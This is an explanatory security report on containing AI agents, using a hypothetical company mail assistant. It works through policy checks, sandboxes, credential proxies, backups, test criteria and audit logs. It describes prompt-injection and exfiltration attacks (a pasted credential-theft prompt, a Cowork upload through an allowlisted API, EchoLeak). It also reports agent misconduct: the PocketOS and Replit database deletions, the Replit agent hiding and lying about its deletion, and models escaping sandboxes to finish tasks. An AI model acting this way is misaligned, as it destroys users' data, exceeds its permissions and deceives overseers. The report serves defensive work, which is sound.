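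These results support auto mode as a replacement for approving actions out of habit, but Anthropic says it does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The classifier also depends on the user's messages accurately reflecting what the user wants. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude Code to send credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request would have looked to a classifier like the employee's own.

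OpenAI advises against relying on such a review alone to prevent effects that must never happen automatically. The company should therefore enforce the mail rule in code and could use a classifier for questions that code cannot answer, such as whether an internal email fits the employee's request. Auto mode also limits how often an agent can keep trying. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it hands control to a person, or stops if no one is available.

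### When nobody can write the right policy

The main objection to policy checks is that someone has to know in advance what the agent should be allowed to do. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, but an agent's task may be a single vague sentence and can change from one message to the next.

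In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects, to say that the work is finished. The right policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The agent now needs different permissions, but its context already contains text that strangers may have written. Starting again with an empty context would be safe but would lose useful information. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good summary may also require reading that one, which a strict policy would forbid.

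In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without a software background, who each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Some set their own standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The share of overreach they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than for people who approved each action separately, and 14.5 points lower than for an automated reviewer. Of their 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", so most decisions came back to them later, and they then approved many actions that nobody had requested. The agent's actions were scripted and the participants had no real money or data at stake, but the study gives little reason to expect employees to write good policies for themselves.

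One reply is that many important limits do not depend on the task. The company can forbid outside email in every session without predicting what Alice will ask for. Such limits address only the worst outcomes, but they do so reliably, and the company can see in advance which work they will block.

When limits depend on the task, a model can propose a policy from the user's request before it reads anything else. Progent lets such a policy become stricter automatically but requires approval to loosen it. That would keep untrusted text from widening the agent's permissions, though the initial policy may still be wrong. Christodorescu and colleagues call for policy languages that let a program determine how each new rule changes what the agent may do.

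The amount of work lost may also fall as models improve, as the multi-CaMeL results suggest. But better planning won't help when the task itself conflicts with the policy. For example, if the policy blocks sending contracts outside the company, an employee who needs to send one to an outside lawyer will need an exception.

The mail assistant can allow an exception without weakening the general rule. When the check refuses an email, the harness shows the employee a separate screen with the lawyer's full address and the contract. If the employee confirms, the harness records permission for that recipient and that exact file, and the check accepts one matching email. The model cannot create this record because the screen is outside the conversation. The employee could still approve a malicious request, so the company should keep such screens rare. For some files, it may also want a second person's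 approval.

These replies are much weaker for an agent with a broad task, such as finding out why a website is slow, because a policy that covers every system it might need to examine gives it very wide access. The company can let such an agent read widely but require approval before it changes anything. That limits damage to the systems, but not what the agent could reveal about them.

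## Isolating agents and keeping credentials out of reach

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do even when nobody has predicted its actions. An agent investigating a slow website may need commands that no policy lists. The company can still decide which machine runs those commands, which folders and networks that machine can reach, and whether it holds any passwords. In its May 2026 account of how it contains Claude, Anthropic uses the term "blast radius" for the damage a failure could do. Better models and safeguards make failures less likely, but the blast radius grows as agents get more capable and gain access to more systems.

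The mail assistant needs isolation too if it can run code, for example to turn an attached spreadsheet into a chart. The recipient check covers only its sending tool, while code can open files and network connections by itself. A company can combine six layers:

| Layer | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File boundary | Access to files outside chosen folders | Damage inside those folders, and leaks of their contents |
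| Process sandbox | Access to the rest of the machine and its network | Flaws in the operating system's kernel, which the sandboxed program shares with other programs |
| Virtual machine | Most attacks on the host machine, even if the agent controls the whole guest system | Shared folders, permitted connections and tools that run outside |
| Outbound-network restriction | Connections to unapproved destinations | Anything an approved destination lets a caller do |
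| Credential proxy | Theft of the credential | Harmful requests that the proxy accepts |
| Backups the agent cannot delete | Permanent loss of the data they contain | Leaks, downtime and the loss of recent changes |

### Files, processes and virtual machines

Anthropic isolates its three main agent products differently. Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer, inside a process sandbox built from tools for macOS and Linux. Commands in the sandbox can read files but can write only in the project folder, and they have no network access by default. The write restriction protects other projects from deletion. But commands can still read a password file elsewhere on the computer unless the developer excludes it, so protecting the password depends on the network restriction, which keeps commands from sending it elsewhere.

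A file boundary can fail if a folder inside it is a link to somewhere else. Anthropic therefore warns that software must follow the link before checking the location it leads to. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a September incident in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 real project files in 103 seconds. Its instructions allowed changes only to a test copy, but a Windows directory junction (a link between folders) led it to misread where the copy ended. A sandbox that allowed writes only to the test copy and checked each file's real location would have blocked the deletions outside it.

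In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a container that lasts for one session. The container uses gVisor, software that handles most of a program's requests itself so that few reach the host's kernel. The code cannot reach the user's own files, which makes this the safest of the three arrangements for the user but the least useful for work on those files.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a shell command is safe. It uses a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, files and list of running programs. The machine can reach only the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder. The user can make a folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but no deletions. The last option may not prevent data loss, because an agent that can't delete a report may still be able to overwrite it with an empty one. For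 the mail assistant's charts, the company could share the attachments read-only and provide a separate folder for the results.

At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the loop that calls the model out of the virtual machine, but the code that Claude runs stayed inside. Anthropic says this changed security little, since the virtual machine still limits what that code can reach. It also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some have to work with programs on the user's computer. Those servers have whatever access the computer gives them, so an administrator has to vet them like any other installed software.

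Isolation also depends on who can switch it off. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a successful prompt injection or a tired user's click can cause a command to run unprotected. The original Cowork design had no component that could grant such an exception. For the mail assistant, it is better to let an administrator allow exceptions in the settings than to let users allow them with a button in the chat.

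Isolation also has to begin before the agent reads anything untrusted. Outside researchers found three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a project folder. In one, Claude Code loaded settings from a downloaded project during start-up, and those settings could trigger a command. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before processing anything from the project.

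### An attack that came through the user

In the internal exercise where Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts, the employee received the prompt in an email that looked like a colleague's request for help. The researcher had placed the harmful instruction among ordinary set-up steps. The result shows that this prompt's success was not a rare accident of sampling, but it can't be used to estimate how often such tricks work in general, because all 25 attempts used the same prompt.

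The instruction came from the user, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

According to Anthropic, only limits on the environment could have stopped this attack. A file boundary would have kept the credentials out of Claude's reach, and a restriction on outbound network traffic would have blocked the upload whatever the user wanted. A company needs both, because with only the file boundary the same trick could still send out the project's own files, and with only the network restriction Claude could still read the credentials and use them at any approved cloud service.

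After the exercise, staff shared the prompt that had worked on Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive marker to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the text. For the same reason, a company that investigates an attack on its mail assistant should keep the malicious email out of any mailbox or folder that an agent reads.

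### A leak through an approved destination

The simplest way to restrict an agent's outbound network access is to block all of it. Most agents need some connections, so the usual compromise is an allowlist of approved destinations, with a proxy that blocks connections to any others. The proxy has to be outside the agent's control, and all outbound traffic has to go through it.

Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own API, because the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the allowlist.

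Anthropic had treated the list as places Claude could contact. It now thinks of each entry as permission to use every function there, which in this case included uploading files to anyone's account. A mail assistant with access to a popular file-sharing service would have the same weakness, since an attacker can open an account there too.

Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that inspects requests to its API and passes only those with the session token issued to that virtual machine, so an attacker's key is rejected. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from other customers' requests. The fix covers only Anthropic's API, so every other service on an allowlist needs a separate check of whose account the data can reach.

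Anthropic notes that the allowlist proxy it wrote itself failed, while the standard virtual machine and sandbox software held. That is a good reason for a small company to use established isolation software and focus its review time on its own additions.

### A proxy that holds the credentials

An agent cannot leak a credential that never enters its sandbox. A credential proxy makes this possible for services that need one:

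1. Code in the sandbox sends its request to the proxy without the real credential.
2. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, identifies the session and checks the destination and the operation.
3. If both are permitted, the proxy adds the credential and forwards the request.
4. It returns the response, after removing any copy of the credential.

Cowork applies the same principle differently. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets a single-session token with fewer permissions. An administrator can cancel that token without affecting the user's own access. Claude could still leak the token, because it is inside the sandbox, but an attacker could do much less with it than with the user's login.

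The second step is easy to neglect. A proxy that adds the credential to every request keeps the credential secret but doesn't protect the mailbox. A stranger's email could lead the assistant to request a deletion, and the proxy would add the credential to that request too. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with the proxy in place of the compiler. The proxy therefore needs the same kind of rules as the policy check, and its credential should have a narrow scope in case a rule is missing.

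### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The credential it used worked as issued. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April and reports that the agent was working on the staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) adds that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless explicitly requested.

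According to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the hosting company, Railway, the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Nobody had asked it to do this, but the agent had decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

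PocketOS had created the token for routine work on internet domain names. In a post copied on Readwise, its founder writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known the token could delete production volumes. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or one environment, but this one covered the entire account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the difference obvious and that the easiest choice gave too much access.

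The backups also seemed to be lost. The founder blamed Railway for keeping them in the same volume as the data, and thought the latest usable copy was three months old. Railway restored the database from separate disaster backups it kept at another site. Tom's Hardware reports that the data was recovered, apparently in full. The OECD entry, an AI-generated summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, which probably describes the situation before the recovery.

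A file boundary could have prevented the deletion by hiding the token. Limiting the token to the staging environment could also have prevented it, because the token could not then have deleted a production volume. A network allowlist would probably not have helped, because work on the staging environment may well have required access to Railway. Once the agent had used the token, the last layer in the table limited the loss: backups that the token could not access. PocketOS apparently didn't know it had these backups, which existed only because its supplier kept them.

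Other Railway customers could not count on the same outcome. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help after losing a volume through the same API on 13 April. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the same 48-hour period to deletions made through its API.

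A 48-hour delay gives people time to notice a deletion, though one made on Friday evening could become final on Sunday evening. The delay also covers only one kind of deletion. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had removed the contents of a database but left the volume in place. The customer asked for the same rescue as PocketOS, and Railway's staff answered that these were "two very different scenarios". An agent with ordinary write access to a database can cause this kind of loss without calling the hosting company's API.

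### Backups the agent cannot delete

A backup is a separate layer of protection only if no credential within the agent's reach can delete or overwrite it. The company can keep the backup under another account, with a minimum storage period that the agent's account can't shorten. Delayed deletion is likewise of little use if the agent can permanently delete the data before the delay ends.

A company can lose any changes made since its last backup. With nightly backups, that is up to a day's changes. PocketOS's latest backup was supposedly three months old, so restoring it would have lost three months of changes. The company also has to keep older backups, because if an agent introduces errors into customers' records for a week before anyone notices, last night's backup contains those errors too.

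Ordinary file storage can serve as this layer for a single user. Cross reports that on 4 November Claude deleted law professor William Baude's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while handling a request to renumber pages. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not reach.

The mail assistant's mailbox needs such a copy if the assistant can delete mail. A backup cannot undo the leak of a contract that the assistant has already sent, so the company depends on the earlier layers to prevent leaks.

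### Testing whether the isolation holds

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached outside systems, as described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in its own cases, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A company therefore has to verify isolation from inside the sandbox. It can place a harmless test file outside the boundary and try to read it, then try to contact a server of its own that is not on the allowlist. Both attempts should fail, and the company should repeat them whenever the configuration changes.

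Capable models can also find gaps that nobody has tested. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. In its May account, Anthropic says that Claude models have escaped sandboxes "helpfully", to complete a task. An agent can do this without hostile instructions if something blocks its task and it finds a way around.

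Newer models seem less inclined to use what they find. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that in November 2026 tests with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. This large improvement reflects a change in the model's tendencies, not a stronger sandbox. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was in a test, so it could behave differently in real use.

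*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports a broader measure, with results that look less reassuring. It tested Claude models on routine tasks in weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier models. The scenarios were deliberately tempting, so these rates don't predict how often an agent would leave a well-built sandbox.

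O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested three remedies: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, having auto mode's classifier check actions, and giving the model a tool for reporting weaknesses. These cut the rate at which the model reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would reduce a rate of one in three to about one in 75. Any company can add a description to its system prompt with almost no effort. The model still decides whether to follow the rules, though, so the company also has to fix the gap in the sandbox.

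### What isolation costs and what it saves

Every layer of isolation removes something an agent could have used. Without network access, a coding agent can't download the software library it needs, and an agent whose container is deleted after each session has to start over in the next one. Virtual machines take longer to start and are one more thing that can break.

Sandboxes can also hide the agent from the company's own defenders. Businesses that considered Cowork asked why their endpoint detection software, which monitors computers for signs of an attack, could not monitor activity inside it. The boundary that contains Claude also keeps that software out. Anthropic currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring. A company that needs to stop an attack in progress may reasonably prefer a weaker sandbox that it can monitor.

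Anthropic argues that tightly limiting what an agent can reach allows people to supervise it less closely. If a command can affect only a disposable copy of a project, nobody needs to approve it. Permission prompts in Claude Code fell by 84% when it gained its sandbox, a reduction that would take 20 prompts a day down to about three.

The argument that fewer approval prompts lead to better decisions assumes that users examine the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic does not report whether they did. The experiment with paid testers gives the argument some support, since they refused dangerous commands more often early in a session than after 50 prompts. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt Claude more often while it works. Interrupting only helps if the user notices the problem in time, and nine seconds would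 not have been long enough in the PocketOS case.

The trade works best for agents whose work, such as code, stays inside the sandbox until someone reviews it. The mail assistant benefits less because its main job is to send messages out of the sandbox. Isolation can make it safe for the assistant to produce charts without approval, but its messages still need the recipient check, and a few also need a person's decision.

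## Assessing a deployed agent step by step

The mail assistant in this assessment serves 500 employees and handles 2,000 tasks a day. It reads, sends and deletes mail with a delegation token, searches the company's documents, and runs code in a sandbox to make charts. It also keeps a memory file for each employee and passes long threads to the summariser. The mail server offers only the scope `mail.send`, so the ban on outside mail still depends on a sentence in the system prompt.

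### Listing what the assistant can reach

The assessor should work from the running system, because design documents often omit later additions. A saved request to the model contains every tool description it receives, and the authorisation server has the current grants. Searching the sandbox for keys may turn up credentials that nobody meant to provide, like the token in the PocketOS case.

| Tool | Credential | Data within reach | Worst result |
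|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Delegation token | The employee's mailbox | Private text enters the context |
| Send mail | Delegation token | Any address | A leak that nobody can undo |
| Delete mail | Delegation token | The employee's mailbox | Loss of records |
| Search documents | The employee's login identity | Files the employee may open | Confidential text enters the context |
| Run code | None, if the sandbox holds | Attachments | A leak through an open network connection |
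| Write to memory | Access to one file | Every later session | A hostile instruction outlasts the session |

The assessor then lists everyone who can put text into the context:

| Writer | How the text arrives |
|---|---|
| Anyone who knows the employee's address | Emails and attachments |
| Colleagues | Emails and shared documents |
| The employee | Requests and pasted text |
| The company's developers | The system prompt and tool descriptions |
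| Suppliers of tools | Tool descriptions and results |
| The assistant and the summariser | Summaries, memory notes and messages to each other |

The last row is easy to forget. A sentence written by a stranger can end up in a summary or a memory note and later appear as the assistant's own text, with no record of who wrote it.

### Tracing paths from text to action

Six writers and six tools make 36 pairs, many of which need little work. For each pair, the assessor works out whether the writer's text could cause a harmful call to that tool and which piece of code, if any, would stop it. The assessor marks the path from writer to tool as open if only the model's judgement would prevent the call.

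An instruction in a stranger's email can reach this agent's sending tool, and attackers have used a similar path. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. The user asks the agent to summarize an email thread that contains a hidden instruction. The instruction changes the task, and the agent uses the user's permissions to send earlier mail and attachments outside.

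An assessment needs to cover sequences of calls as well as single calls, because permitted calls can cause harm in combination. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, every call is within the agent's permissions. Crafted input leads the agent to treat valid records as old and delete them, and the agent then uses its email tool to send the affected data out.

Paths can also run from one employee to another. If someone saves a supplier's attachment in a shared folder, every assistant that searches the folder may read it.

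A published list of risks can help the assessor find missing paths. OWASP (2025) developed its Top 10 for Agentic Applications with more than 100 industry experts, researchers and practitioners. The examples in this table apply its ten categories to the mail assistant:

| OWASP category | Example in the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A stranger's email turns a request for a summary into forwarding |
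| Tool misuse and exploitation | The assistant sends a confidential file to the wrong colleague |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The summariser gets a copy of the assistant's token and can send mail |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A supplier changes a tool description after the company has reviewed it |
| Unexpected code execution | An attached spreadsheet leads the assistant to run harmful code |
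| Memory and context poisoning | A stranger's instruction ends up in the memory file |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Another program poses as the summariser |
| Cascading failures | One false summary spreads as other assistants summarise it again |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | An employee approves a payment because the assistant wrongly says it checked the supplier |
| Rogue agents | The assistant deletes mail without being asked and hides it |

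*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) connects most of its categories to real incidents or demonstrated attacks. Its example of a rogue agent is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database. Sotiropoulos reports that, according to Replit's chief executive, the agent then "hid it and lied about it".

### The tests and their pass criteria

| Test | What the assessor does | Pass criterion |
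|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | Fills the context past four compactions | Every rule is complete in the context each time, and no forbidden action takes effect |
| Failure rate | Repeats each open path with varied senders, tasks and wording | The upper confidence bound is below the claimed rate |
| Direct access | Uses the assistant's credential from a script, without the model | The servers refuse every forbidden operation and accept every permitted one |
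| Revocation | Withdraws access while the assistant is sending mail | No operation succeeds more than 60 seconds later |
| Log | Compares the action log with the mail server's log | Every action appears in both |

The company should set the criteria before the tests begin, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the assistant achieves. The 60-second limit is an example, and a company that handles payments might need a shorter one.

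**Standing rules.** With the earlier token budget and emails of average length, the 55th email triggers the first compaction. If each summary takes up 3,000 tokens, every 54 further emails trigger another, so four compactions take about 217 emails. After each compaction, a program compares the stored rules with the context the harness sends to the model. If the harness pins its rules, any missing rule is a bug. The assessor then requests an action that each rule forbids and a similar one that it permits. The test should include rules that an employee adds in the chat.

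**Failure rate.** Supporting a claim that fewer than 0.1% of runs fail takes 2,995 independent runs without a failure. If each run makes two model calls with 26,000 input tokens each, the total input costs about $1,560 at GPT-6 Astra's normal price, without caching. With 150,000 tokens per call, it costs about $9,000. Testing all 36 pairs this way would be expensive, so the assessor should save the repeated runs for open paths. Where code blocks the action, the assessor should test the code directly.

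**Direct access.** The assessor writes a short script that presents the assistant's token to the mail server and tries to send a message to an outside test address, read another employee's test mailbox, and use the token after it expires. The script also presents the token to the calendar server, which should reject a token issued for mail. It runs the permitted operations as a control, because the servers would refuse every request made with a broken token and the test would seem to pass.

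This test is quick, and its result doesn't depend on how the model's output varies between runs. The mail assistant fails it because the outside message arrives. The script bypasses the harness, and any other program with the token could too. A domain check in the harness alone would therefore still let the message through, so the check belongs at the mail server.

**Revocation.** The assistant sends one test email a second to an internal mailbox, and an administrator withdraws its access partway through. The time of the last accepted email shows how long withdrawal takes. If the server accepts ten-minute tokens without contacting the issuer, the assistant could keep sending for almost ten minutes and would fail the test. The assessor should repeat the test while the summariser is working, because the summariser has its own token. The administrator should be whoever would be on duty during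 a real incident and should use only the written instructions.

**Retesting.** A new model or system prompt can change how often the assistant breaks rules, so it requires repeating the tests of standing rules and failure rates. A new tool also requires tracing paths again and running a direct-access test. Changes to credentials or servers require repeating the direct-access and revocation tests.

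Providers can change a model without notice, so the company should also run a small test every night. Thirty varied runs have a 96% chance of catching a rise in the failure rate to 10%, but only a 26% chance of catching a rise to 1%. The nightly test can therefore reveal a serious fault, but it can't replace the full test.

### How the three properties combine

Suppose the assistant sends an unwanted email outside the company in 0.1% of tasks, an invented rate that a developer might well consider good. At 2,000 tasks a day, the company should expect two such emails a day, or about 500 in a year of 250 working days. A trial with 20 employees, each giving the assistant four tasks a day for ten days, would cover 800 tasks and have a 45% chance of producing no such emails.

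Limited context, varying outputs and broad permissions can each contribute to the rate. Suppose that in 20 of the day's tasks, something in the context favours sending mail outside, such as an employee's request or a stranger's message. Compaction has removed the rule in 20% of those tasks. The assistant tries to send the email in 40% of cases without the rule and 2.5% of cases with it. The credential allows every attempt:

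emails per day = 20 × (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.025) × 1 = 2

Pinning the rule reduces the 0.2 to zero and leaves 0.5 emails a day. A model that breaks visible rules half as often reduces the 0.025 to 0.0125 and leaves 1.8 emails a day. Repeatable inference would make individual failures easier to investigate but would not by itself lower the average over many different tasks. A domain check at the mail server reduces the final 1 to zero, whatever the other numbers are.

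The domain check still does nothing about a confidential file that goes to the wrong person inside the company.

### Ranking the fixes

To rank the fixes, the company needs an estimate of what each kind of failure costs. These figures are also invented:

- An outside leak costs $2,000 on average and happens twice a day, for a daily loss of $4,000.
- A leak to the wrong colleague costs $300 and happens three times a day, for a daily loss of $900.
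- A stolen credential costs $500,000 and happens once in 1,000 days, for an average daily loss of $500.
- A wrongly deleted email costs $200 and happens once a day.

The table is based on three assumptions: employees catch two thirds of the internal leaks when the harness prompts them to confirm confidential attachments, a credential proxy prevents 90% of the losses from theft, and backups recover 95% of the value of deleted mail.

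| Fix | Daily loss removed if done first | Daily loss removed after the domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Domain check at the mail server | $4,000 | Already done |
| Pinning the mail rule | $3,000 | $0 |
| Confirming confidential attachments | $600 | $600 |
| Credential proxy | $450 | $450 |
| Backups the assistant cannot delete | $190 | $190 |

Pinning falls from second place to last once the domain check is in place, because both fixes address the same loss. The company should therefore recalculate the ranking after each fix. Pinning may still be worthwhile because it protects rules that no code enforces and, with the ban still in its context, the assistant will waste less time on emails the server refuses.

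The assessor should also consider the largest loss a single incident could cause. A stolen credential costs less per day on average than leaks to the wrong colleague, but a small company might not survive a loss of $500,000, so it could be worth installing the credential proxy earlier than the table suggests.

### What the action log should contain

The log needs one entry for every tool call, including those that a check refused. An entry for the contract might look like this:

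```
time:       09:07:31
person:     alice
agent:      mail-assistant, build 212
authority:  token 7f3a, mail.send, expires 09:10
rule:       recipient-policy, version 14
tool call:  send_email, to outside lawyer, contract.pdf
decision:   refuse, recipient outside company domains
result:     not sent
request:    88213
```

Separate fields for the person and the agent help organisations tell their actions apart. In a January 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey with 228 responses, more than two thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish the two. The identity company Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

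The authority field records what the token allowed at that moment, so the investigator can compare this with the assistant's effective authority for Alice's task. The rule version matters if someone later changes the policy, because without it an investigator might conclude that the check had failed when it had correctly applied an older rule.

The decision and the result need separate fields, because the check can allow an email that the mail server then rejects. The harness should write the decision before it acts and the result afterwards. If it crashes in between, the entry has no result, and the investigator knows to look for the email in the server's log. The harness should not take an irreversible action if it can't write to the log.

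Ordinary code has to write these entries, because the Replit case suggests that a model's account of its own actions is not a substitute. The assistant must not have permission to edit the log. To make later changes detectable, the company can include in each entry a checksum of the previous one and keep a copy of the latest checksum elsewhere.

The request number links the entry to the replay record. The company can keep the much smaller action log for years after deleting that record. At five calls per task and one kilobyte per entry, the log grows by about 10 megabytes a day.

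To test the log, the assessor picks a day and compares the emails sent in the assistant's name on the mail server with the entries in the log. If an email has no entry, something used the credential outside the harness. If the log lists a sent email that is not on the server, the log is wrong.

### How many organisations can audit their agents

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A larger share, 84%, said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems.

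In the same survey, 70% of organisations said their AI now decides and acts alone in at least some cases where a person had to sign off a year earlier. Since 51% can't audit every action, and the two figures add up to 121%, at least 21% must both have removed some approvals and be unable to audit every action.

*Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Illumio, a company that sells network segmentation, published the survey and that the respondents came from 10 markets. Illumio's products limit what systems can reach, so it benefits if companies worry about agents with too much access. That interest alone does not easily explain some of the results. For example, 69% of respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25% named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls.

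About a quarter of respondents (24%) said AI had reached data it should not have, and the same share said it had produced or triggered an unauthorised action. The headline figure, that 76% reported an "issue or warning sign", is much less informative because it includes risky recommendations that people may not have followed.

In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks but kept human review for riskier ones, and only 13% reported full autonomy. According to The Paypers, Token Security commissioned the survey, which had 418 respondents in January 2026. The results are compatible with Illumio's 70%, although they give a different impression of how much freedom agents have, because an organisation can remove approval for minor actions and keep it for major ones.

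In a survey of 202 decision-makers at large organisations, sponsored by Cequence Security, another vendor, 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access, according to TechInformed. Of all respondents, 29% reported a measurable effect and 36% reported a near miss. All four surveys rely on respondents' accounts of their own organisations, and all four sponsors sell security products, so the surveys' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The surveys are also no substitute for matching one's own logs.

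### What OWASP and NIST ask for

On 2 December 2026, OWASP's website still presented the 9 December 2025 edition as its list for agents. The list mainly catalogues risks and mitigations. Sotiropoulos's summary recommends strict tool scopes, sandboxes, approval for individual actions, validation of anything that enters memory, logs that record where data came from, and regular red teaming. It also warns against treating assurance as "one and done". The identity company Descope quotes OWASP's advice to issue short-lived, narrow tokens for each task.

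NIST has not yet published a draft of its control overlays for agents. An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and set their parameters. With an overlay for agents, a company could assess an agent using the same methods it already uses for other software.

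NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed use cases, including one for single agents and one for several agents working together. The mail assistant would probably fall under the single-agent overlay, or the multi-agent one because of the summariser. ExecutiveGov reports that the concept paper's example of an agent system is an office copilot that creates calendar entries. Only the predictive AI use case has an annotated outline, from January 2026. NIST renamed the project on 20 October, after an executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

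In October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, published more specific government advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say some may also apply to companies that deploy them. The table compares the tests in this assessment with Sotiropoulos's summary and the agencies' advice on preparation.

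| Test | OWASP summary | NIST, NSA and CISA on preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Rules after several compactions | Covers poisoned memory, but not rules lost in a summary | No such test |
| Enough runs for a claimed rate | Regular red teaming, with no number of runs | Red teaming, with no number of runs |
| Credential without the model | Narrow permissions, but no such test | Least privilege and tests of controls, but not this one specifically |
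| Revocation during a task | Continuous authorisation, but no timed test | Rapid termination and drills, but no time limit |
| Retest after changes | Repeated assurance, without a list of changes | Tests before deployment |

OWASP's full document may contain more detail than the summary. The omissions are understandable because both texts have to suit many kinds of agent, and a pass criterion such as 60 seconds depends on the system. But a company could follow all of this advice and still not know whether its agent follows the mail rule after the fourth compaction.

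NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed, which excludes actions caused primarily by prompt injection. A company that used this definition unchanged for its own reports would leave out contracts that the assistant sent because of a stranger's email. It should count those too, under a separate label, because a missing rule and a hostile email may need different fixes even when the log entries look the same.
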